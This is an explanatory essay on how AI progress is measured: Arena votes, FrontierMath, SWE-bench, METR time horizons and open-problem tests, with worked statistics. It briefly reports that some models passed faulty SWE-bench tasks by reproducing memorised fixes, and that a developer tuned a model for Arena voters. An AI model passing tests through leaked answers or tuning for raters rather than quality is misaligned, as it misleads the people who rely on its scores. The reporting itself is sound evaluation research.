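People who use AI every day also form a view of whether it is improving. In January 2025 Garrison Lovely argued in Time magazine, in *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, that models were improving quickly in technical fields where most people wouldn't notice. Others thought there was little to notice. That March, a LessWrong user called lc, who was building software to find security flaws, published *Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit*. The post reported that the models released since the previous summer had made no significant difference to the team's work. In August, after OpenAI released GPT-5, Cal Newport asked in The New Yorker, *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*

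Lovely's explanation has held up much better than the idea that AI progress had stopped. Anthropic's internal figures begin in the month Newport's article came out, and the success rate on its staff's hardest coding tasks had doubled by December. The following May, an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. By June 2026, Mythos 5 was far better than Opus 4.8 at exploit development, a skill closely related to lc's work, and Opus 4.8 was newer than any model lc had tried.

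lc may still have been right about the models of early 2025, because the team had tested them on its own work, which is better evidence than a general feeling. But it would have been a mistake to forecast the progress of AI as a whole from a few disappointing releases on one kind of task.

Surveys collect such impressions more systematically. Anthropic's June report linked about 9,700 users' answers to their usage records. Users' views of how much of their work AI could already do varied with their experience, location and job. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share within a year. These answers may reflect the respondent's job as much as the model. The respondents were also all fairly regular users of Claude.

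People's choice of model is some indirect evidence of whether they can tell stronger models from weaker ones. On paid Claude accounts in February 2026, people used Opus for 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. Some may have noticed that Opus did better on hard work, but they also knew its name and reputation, and using it heavily brought them closer to their usage limits. A fair test would have to hide which model people were using.

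### Votes between unnamed models

Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley helped to launch in 2023, does hide it. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better response. The site turns the votes into ratings with the formula

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

This is the same S-shaped curve as in the item-response example, with the rival's rating in place of the task's difficulty. A 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

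Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the difference in rating between the first and tenth models fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in about a year. These percentages are hard to interpret because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. At the ratings of the time, the change meant that the top model would beat the tenth in roughly 60% of votes instead of roughly 70%. The gap narrowed partly because competitors caught up, which can happen even while every model improves quickly.

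Easy requests also shrink the gaps between models. Suppose two models are equally good on 90% of requests, so that votes on those split evenly, and the stronger model wins 80% of the votes on the rest. It then wins 53% of all votes, a rating lead of about 21 points. If visitors sent only the hard requests, its lead would be about 241 points. Distinguishing 53% from an even split with reasonable confidence takes around 1,100 votes, so a user comparing a few dozen answers would be unlikely to notice the difference.

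Voters also reward style. In *Does Style Matter?* (2024), the Arena's researchers added the length and formatting of each answer to their statistical model to estimate the ratings if every model wrote in a similar style. Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two small models, fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

Developers can exploit this by tuning a model for voters, which can greatly change its rating. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation, and that version reached second place. The version Meta had released to the public ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

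Correcting for style helps when voters can recognise the better answer but also like longer ones. It can't make up for knowledge they lack. A voter who can't tell which of two models' proofs is valid can judge them on little besides length, confidence and layout.

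## What fixed benchmarks show before and after they saturate

Experts settle a benchmark's right answers before any model sees the questions, so scoring doesn't depend on voters who can recognise a valid proof. Every model also gets the same tasks, so a change in what people ask can't hide an improvement, as it can in usage records. A benchmark can show a large gain clearly as long as its tasks are neither far too easy nor far too hard.

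### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and the leading models solved under 2% of it when it came out in November 2024. Models improved so quickly that in July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a further 50 problems at research level. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems. Each spent some weeks on a small piece of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch said on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

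| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | Corrected |

The GPT-5 Pro score comes from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, the next two from The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*, and the rest from 量子位.

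Part of the jump between GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol came from repairs to the test. Epoch AI had rechecked a sample of FrontierMath problems and found errors in about one in 20. OpenAI later found more errors than expected, so Epoch had two AI models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to review. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of problems across all tiers. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 problems and removed 7, leaving 43. If all 19 errors had made the grader reject correct answers, a mathematician who solved every problem would have scored 62% on the original 50.

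Errors like these are easy to overlook while models are weak, because a wrong answer in the key lowers a model's score only when the model solves that problem correctly. If 38% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that can solve 5% of the problems loses about 2 percentage points, while a model that can solve all of them loses 38.

Two of the 43 problems are public, and Epoch normally tests models on the other 41. A score of 97.6% is 40 out of 41, and 90.2% is 37 out of 41. The three-problem difference between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5 is about 1.4 times the standard error, the typical size of a chance difference, so it doesn't establish which model is better. Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated in September, after Astra solved the only problem that no earlier model had solved. Scores had risen very sharply in 14 months, but the test can no longer rank the strongest models.

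OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, which is a reason to be suspicious of its models' scores. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 25% on the problems OpenAI could see and 55% on the 20 it couldn't. The difference was not statistically significant, and cheating would have produced the opposite pattern. Claude Fable 5's score of 90.2% is better evidence that the gain was real, because Anthropic had no such access.

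A model can reach the correct final answer without doing the mathematics the problem's author had in mind. GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved one problem with the help of a 2011 preprint that the problem's author didn't know about. In Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, the mathematician Jay Pantone accepted models' solutions to two of his problems but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Pantone also wrote the last problem to be solved, and he found Astra's method for it quite close to his own.

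### An index of saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tried to measure saturation consistently across 60 text-based benchmarks. They distinguish saturation from stagnation. In both, the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable, but in stagnation those scores are well below the ceiling, so a better kind of model may still pull ahead. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, where stagnation ended when a better kind of model did so.

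Their index uses the best score, s₁, the fifth-best score, s₅, and the number of questions, n:

n_eff = n^0.5

SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, so R compares that difference with chance variation. The index S is 1 when the five models tie and falls towards 0 as the best model's lead grows. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9.

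Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 93%. The effective number of questions is 100, so SE is √(0.1126/100), or about 0.034. R is then 0.02/0.034, or about 0.60, and S is about 0.70, just enough to count as high saturation.

An ordinary statistical test would use all 10,000 questions. SE would then be a tenth as large, R would be about 6 and S would be practically 0. Chance would almost never produce a difference that large, so the benchmark easily distinguishes these two models, even though it counts as highly saturated on the index.

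Akhtar and colleagues take the square root of the number of questions because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise get extremely low values. This practical reason doesn't show that 10,000 questions are worth only 100. A better argument for some reduction is that wrong answer keys and sensitivity to wording cause errors that don't shrink as a test gets longer, but the right reduction would differ between benchmarks.

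They also recalculated the index with other settings:

| Change to the index | Rank correlation with the original | Benchmarks that stayed in the same band |
|---|---|---|
| Top three models instead of top five | 0.92 | 48.3% |
| Full number of questions | 0.92 | 18.3% |
| Number of questions ignored | 0.88 | 23.3% |

The order of the benchmarks hardly changes, but most move to a different one of the five bands, usually a neighbouring one. In the worked example, S is about 0, 0.70 or 0.996, depending on how the formula treats n. The index is therefore more useful for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated than for counting how many are saturated.

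The formula also leaves out half of the definition because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so it can't distinguish saturation from stagnation. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, and S was 0.92. On LiveBench, a regularly updated test, S was 0.99 with scores of around 79%. A much stronger model could still stand out on LiveBench but has almost no room to do so on MATH-500. The scores are therefore needed alongside the index to judge whether a benchmark could still reveal a sudden gain.

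### Which benchmarks wear out

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The researchers examined 14 properties that might explain it, such as a benchmark's age, size, languages, answer format and how its creators collected the questions. Age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those over five years old, though this simple comparison was not statistically significant.

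The effect of benchmark size is partly built into the formula. If the number of questions quadruples and the top scores stay the same, S is squared. The example's 0.70 would fall to 0.49, and the benchmark would no longer count as highly saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that keeping the questions private prevents saturation, and the slides list private test sets among the safeguards that don't work. But the study compared only four private benchmarks with 56 public ones. A single benchmark changes the private group's saturated share by 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a substantial benefit.

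FrontierMath Tier 4 saturated in 14 months even though most of its problems were private. Keeping problems private mainly keeps the answers out of models' training data, and can't stop models from getting better at mathematics. The best-known programming benchmark shows how answers can get into training data when problems are public.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, then writes its own change. The change passes if it satisfies tests that the model can't see. OpenAI had three experts check each task before publishing the benchmark in August 2024, and it became a standard measure of AI's programming ability.

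*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives OpenAI's reasons for dropping the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have meant that models were improving more slowly. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and serious faults were found in 59.4% of the tasks.

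Most of the faults made the tests reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required particular details of the solution. One required a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description left out, as in one task that described a single problem but had tests covering three.

About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty. If no honest solution could pass them and all the other tasks were sound, the highest fair score would be about 84%. A best score of 80.9% would then be close to that maximum, and observers could learn very little about the models from the slowdown.

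However, models can pass a faulty task if they have memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had thought nearly impossible. One depended on a parameter that the description didn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the parameter had appeared in a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some tasks, each of the three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

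An Anthropic model has since scored 93.9%, so it must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 faulty tasks. It may have been very good at guessing what the tests required, or it may have seen the solutions in training. Faulty tests lower scores and leaked answers raise them, but the total score doesn't show the size of either effect. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed", although Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5% to 10%.

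OpenAI recommended a harder replacement, SWE-bench Pro, whose best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks were broken too, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some of the broken tasks had tests that accepted incomplete fixes.

### Code that passes but that nobody would accept

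Even a sound test may check only part of the job. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. Five models released between 2024 and late 2025 wrote them, and 265 of the solutions had passed the automated tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each one.

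The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. They approved only 68%, although the projects had already accepted all of them, which shows how much such judgments vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% counted as 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than by the automated tests.

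The maintainers' objections ranged from untidy code to failure to fix the problem. METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't do acceptable work, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, and better prompting might have fixed many of the faults. But a pass on this benchmark is a lower bound on a model's ability to satisfy the tests, which is a narrower skill than writing code that a project would use.

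This doesn't necessarily make the benchmark worse at detecting gains. If it overstated every model's usefulness by the same amount, it would still show the full size of an improvement. The maintainers' scores did rise 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly, but METR considers that weak evidence, and the difference was no longer significant when the analysis included only models that had been the best of their time.

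The reviews also revealed progress that a single pass rate would have hidden. The share of changes that maintainers would accept barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but far more of Opus 4's rejected changes passed the automated tests and fell short only on code quality.

### Running out of upper bounds

AI companies also use benchmarks in their safety policies to put an upper bound on what a model can do, because they often justify releasing a model by pointing to dangerous tasks it can't do. Some evaluators argue that fixed benchmarks will soon be unable to provide that bound.

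Fixed benchmarks can saturate quickly. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was extremely hard for AI in early 2024 and close to saturated about a year later. Researchers responded with harder tests, including METR's set of long programming tasks, but by early 2026 the best models could do most of those too. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached the top of Anthropic's tests for one danger level, the company fell back on a survey of its own researchers.

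Harder tests are also increasingly expensive. GPQA cost around $100,000, which surprised many academics at the time. Suppose evaluators now want 50 new tasks that each take an expert 32 hours, with two experts attempting each one to measure how long it takes people. That would require 3,200 hours of specialist work and likely cost more than $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. The questions that still separate the best models are also the ones the fewest people can write. Because everyone benefits from a good benchmark, whoever builds it has less reason to spend as much as it is worth.

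A million dollars is not much to a company that trains frontier models, so the cost is mainly a problem for universities and small research groups. Money is less help in shortening the time it takes to build a test, and if that takes a year, models may saturate the test before it is finished. The evaluators predicted that if progress continued at the same rate, by the middle of 2027 no benchmark score from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in a frontier model.

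Later results have mostly supported their view. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, as well as the result on Tier 4. An earlier attempt to find a limit on FrontierMath also shows how quickly models can pass such limits. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the problems 32 times and found only one solved problem that no other run had solved, which suggested that the models of the time had almost reached their limit. But ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other model had, and later models solved many more.

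The evaluators accept that harder tests are still possible if someone pays for them. In reply, one reader suggested testing models on problems that no human has solved, where several models could try the same problem before anyone publishes an answer. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a test of this kind, on which Astra scored 3%. Another suggestion was to have models run simulated businesses or play games in which a better result is always possible. It might also be possible to test models on real work that needs doing anyway.

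One participant objected that turning to unsolved problems would mean admitting that AI can already do whatever people can reliably and measurably do. Another answered that proving theorems is like chess, a search through a fairly simple space, so computers could surpass people at it long before matching them at everything else.

If that answer is right, a low score on unsolved problems can also give only limited reassurance. A model might fail at nearly all of the open Erdős problems and still be able to break into a company's network. Ruling that out would take very hard cybersecurity tasks and a serious effort to help the model succeed at them. If the model does have the ability, an accurate test won't produce a reassuring upper bound, however much the evaluators spend.

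## Long tasks timed against human experts

METR's time horizon measures a model by the length of the tasks it can do, because tasks can always be made longer, while a benchmark score can't rise above 100%. A model's 50% time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure, and METR's chart of it is probably the best-known picture of AI progress. In 2026 the strongest models reached the upper limit of what METR's tasks could measure.

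### From timed tasks to a single number

METR starts by collecting self-contained tasks whose results a program can check. Its January 2026 suite had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they took people from a second to more than 20 hours.

METR then pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no valid timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

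Staff then choose a scaffold for the model using a small set of practice tasks, run the model about six to eight times on each task in the main set, and check suspicious runs for cheating. This takes at least a week or two, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, and h and β are chosen to best match the model's successes and failures. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%, so h is the time horizon. The slope, β, sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response curve again, with log t as the task's difficulty and log h as the model's ability.

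Suppose a model succeeds in 18 of 20 attempts at 15-minute tasks, 15 of 20 at one-hour tasks, 10 of 20 at four-hour tasks and 5 of 20 at 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall from 9 to 3 to 1 to one third, so making a task four times as long divides the odds by three. The curve fits these results exactly with h at four hours and β at about 0.79. The model's 80% time horizon is 42 minutes, where the curve reaches 80%. The table adds two stronger models with the same slope.

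| Length of task | Success with a 4-hour horizon | With a 16-hour horizon | With a 64-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 90% | 96% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 75% | 90% | 96% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 16 hours | 25% | 50% | 75% |

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The model succeeds on about half of tasks of that length, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project. METR compares them with what a new hire or a freelancer could do, and someone who knew the code well would often be faster.

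### How the scale ran out

In the January 2026 suite, 31 of the 228 tasks took people eight hours or more, and none took over 30 hours. METR first put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably consistent with the data) of 6 to 98 hours. A correction in March lowered this to about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the corrected interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

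An early version of Claude Mythos Preview set the next record in May. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's result as "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and notes that only five of the tasks were that long. The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was already lopsided in late 2025, on METR's smaller original suite, according to *How to game the METR plot*.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Estimate ÷ lower end | Upper end ÷ estimate |
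|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first figure | 14.5 h | 6 to 98 h | 2.4 | 6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected | 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h | 1.9 | 3.4 |

The intervals extend further above the estimate than below it because the suite has many tasks that a weaker model would fail but very few that a stronger one would fail. In the worked example, a model with a four-hour horizon fails a quarter of the one-hour tasks and half of the four-hour ones. METR has plenty of tasks of those lengths, so it can tell fairly confidently when a model's horizon is longer than four hours. Telling a 16-hour horizon from a 64-hour one depends much more on the longest tasks. If METR had five 16-hour tasks, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve at least four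 of them 19% of the time, and a model with a 64-hour horizon would do so 63% of the time, so a score of four out of five would be consistent with either horizon.

Running the model again on the same five tasks adds only limited information, because the results tend to repeat. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a given task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. Repeated runs show whether the model can do those particular tasks, but METR needs to know how it would do on other tasks of the same length.

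The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours covers a factor of more than 12. METR's trend at the time was a doubling about every four months, so the interval spans well over a year of progress. METR calculates each model's interval separately, but much of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the suite, and models that attempt the same tasks share that uncertainty. Comparisons between models are therefore more precise than the intervals suggest. METR could be fairly sure that one model had beaten another and still have little idea how long a task the better one could do.

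In May, METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. By autumn it was relying on other evidence. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September, before the model's release, it judged the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. It based this judgment mainly on one task, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and on information from Anthropic's staff and a questionnaire.

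### One model, five horizons

Near the end of the scale, the result also depends on how the analyst fits the curve. In March, METR corrected its software, which had included a penalty that made every curve slightly too flat. Because there were few long tasks to constrain the far end, the flatter curves reached 50% at longer task lengths, which raised the horizon by up to a fifth for the strongest models.

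Failing a few easy tasks can raise a model's measured horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people a few minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The original curve had been flat enough to allow for those failures, and without them it could be steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

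METR (2026) had described a related problem in January. With only two numbers to adjust, the curve can't fit its top and bottom separately, so better results on very long tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. A more flexible curve would avoid this, but METR wanted a method that people could easily understand.

METR's March analysis tried several other reasonable choices on Claude Opus 4.6:

| What METR changed | 50% horizon |
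|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 h 59 min |
| Counted every task under 15 minutes as solved | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Left out the tasks that are public | 7 h 11 min |
| Left out public tasks and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Leaving out public tasks guards against leaked answers, and the resulting drop in the estimate came almost entirely from four machine-learning tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are genuine because the model also does well on similar tasks elsewhere. Even if they are, the estimate relies too heavily on a few tasks, since four of the suite's 228 account for nearly five of the model's 12 hours.

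The adjustment for human times matters because the times are rough. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task is more likely to rank among the longest if its time came out too high, so the longest tasks are probably a little shorter than they look. METR's best guess is that correcting for this would cut the horizons of top models by around 30%, but it can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

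Another correction raises the estimates instead. METR averages only the successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for hours and gave up. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) took failed attempts into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%. The lowest figure in the table should therefore not be treated as the most accurate. All five figures are within the published interval, which fairly reflects how much METR knew.

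### Why the trend is sturdier than the hours

ErnestScribbler also tested how the errors affect the doubling time, the number of months it takes the best horizon to double. If the human times are all too long or too short by the typical difference between people, every horizon changes by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have on every task, horizons of 5 and 12 hours should be 2.5 and 6. The second is still 2.4 times the first, so the growth rate is the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change that rate. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, the long tasks would have taken an ordinary professional even longer than recorded, and horizons would have grown faster than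 the chart shows.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned whether a tenfold increase in horizon means the same thing everywhere on the chart. METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a curve that can bend to fit the data, and fitted it to results from 26 AI models on all 228 tasks. They also gave each task its own difficulty, as in the item-response method, so that two tasks of the same length could differ in difficulty.

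The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so longer tasks in that range were barely harder for AI than shorter ones. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did.

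Most of that improvement came from older models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, so the criticism barely changes the estimates for recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities almost exactly matched METR's published horizons. This suggests that the chart has been tracking a real improvement in ability, and that its weak point is the labeling in minutes and hours. The ability matters more than the label for judging whether a new model is a big step up.

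Forecasts are less well supported. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four differently shaped trends to the January data. All four matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so choosing among them requires some other argument about where AI is heading.

The evidence so far is against one such argument. *METR time horizons now 10x year* reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. In late 2026, horizons were still growing about tenfold a year.

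### The November 2026 update

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, published by METR on 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models on abilities that matter for automating AI research and modelled METR's own capability index. The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite.

Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is 2.5 times the 16 hours of Mythos Preview, about five months earlier. A doubling time of 3.6 months would give a factor of 2.6 over that period. The close match is weaker evidence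 than it seems because 16 hours was only a minimum, but the figures show no sign of a slowdown.

Progress was faster than an informed forecaster had expected. In January Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours and gave a 20% chance that it would pass 40 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too cautious.

The longer tasks restore some room to measure further gains, but according to Faisal, most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. Timing four people on a 40-hour task takes the equivalent of a month of one person's full-time work. Random errors in the estimates partly cancel out over many tasks, but adding tasks does not correct a shared tendency to guess too high.

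An error like this can change the doubling time because it affects long tasks more than short ones. From Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the best horizon rose from about 5 hours to about 40, doubling three times in ten months. If the experts' guesses for week-long tasks are double the true times, the latest horizon is really about 20 hours, and it doubled only twice, or once every five months. ErnestScribbler's reassuring result came from data in which people had done most of the tasks, so it may not apply to the new suite.

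Nguyen and Fithian had warned a month earlier that tasks beyond the old range might not follow the straight line. A job can take a person two weeks because every step depends on the last, or because it involves a lot of routine work. METR tries to exclude the second kind, and treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, but few real projects divide so neatly into separate parts. If many of the new tasks are long without being much harder, the curve will have another flat stretch, and horizons will rise sharply when models cross it.

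*BRIDGE* (2026) estimates how long tasks take humans without timing anyone on them. It infers each task's difficulty from which models solve it, uses METR's timed tasks to learn how difficulty relates to human time, and applies that relationship to other benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. The method is cheap, but it assumes the same straight-line relationship between difficulty and human time. It is least useful for the tasks that METR most needs, because a task that no model has solved could be slightly or far too hard for today's models.

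### Work that needs judgement

Programs can check the results of METR's original tasks, so reinforcement learning may have improved models more on these tasks than on work whose quality nobody can judge quickly. METR included some of this harder-to-judge work in November.

In one task, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

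Models still made real progress at designing evaluations, even though METR had no use for the designs. METR rated models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". But a scale with a few verbal grades can't show whether models are improving at this as fast as they are at programming. METR has only a few judgement tasks, and its staff have to read every answer, so it can't simply run hundreds more. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish.

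Other evidence also suggests that models do worse on real jobs than their horizons imply. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models tested met Epoch AI's standard for employees on tasks from its own work. The six included the two that lead Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) tried to measure the gap between METR's chart and performance on real tasks, using figures that OpenAI and Google published about AI use by their own staff. Naam puts the horizon on real tasks, at 80% success, at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long.

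Part of this gap is unsurprising, because METR has always warned that its tasks are tidier than real work and that horizons in different fields could differ by several orders of magnitude. Naam also compares the companies' data with other people's extrapolations at the 80% level, where METR's own curve fits worst. His second finding is that OpenAI's horizon on real tasks grew much more slowly than the extrapolations did between June and October, which is a more serious problem for anyone using the chart to detect gains. Four months at one company are too little to establish a trend, but if the difference persists, a doubling on METR's chart will correspond to a much smaller change in what models can do for their users.

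## Problems without a known answer or a top score

Unsolved problems can show that a model is strong without anyone having to time people on very long tasks, which METR finds difficult. For example, a model could prove a theorem that mathematicians have failed to prove for decades. Open-ended optimization, such as a contest to make a program run faster, has no maximum score, so a stronger model usually has room to beat a weaker one.

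### Checking an answer that nobody has

The problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* had no known solutions, so Epoch chose ones for which a program could check a proposed solution. One problem asked for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their places. Such a grid is very hard to find, but a program can check one by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. In August 2026 an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude, and Epoch provisionally counted the problem as solved by AI.

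Many important questions don't fit this format because their answers are long written arguments, which a program can't easily check. Epoch dropped two problems because its programs could not reliably recognise correct solutions, and two more because solving them would not have been notable enough. It dropped another when it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough to check. Until then, a model's failure on that problem would have looked like a weakness in the model.

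In February 2026, a group of mathematicians launched First Proof, which used ten questions from their own research. They had already solved the questions and kept the solutions encrypted for a short time, so models were unlikely to have seen the solutions. But the mathematicians had to hold back finished work, and each question could be used only once.

Lists of open problems can also be out of date. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős changed from "open" to "solved" on the main list between the start of 2024 and August 2025, although some of the solutions were years old. Finding a forgotten paper shows that a model can search well, but not that it can prove something new.

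It can also be hard to decide who solved a problem. In August, Epoch credited the solution of a problem about the Mathieu group M23 to humans, because one of the solvers said it was practically impossible to separate the AI's reasoning from theirs. In September it added a "human + AI" label for work in which AI was essential but didn't act alone, and advised analysts who need a yes-or-no answer to count such cases as AI solutions. The number of solutions credited to AI can therefore change when the labeling rules change.

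### Counting solved problems

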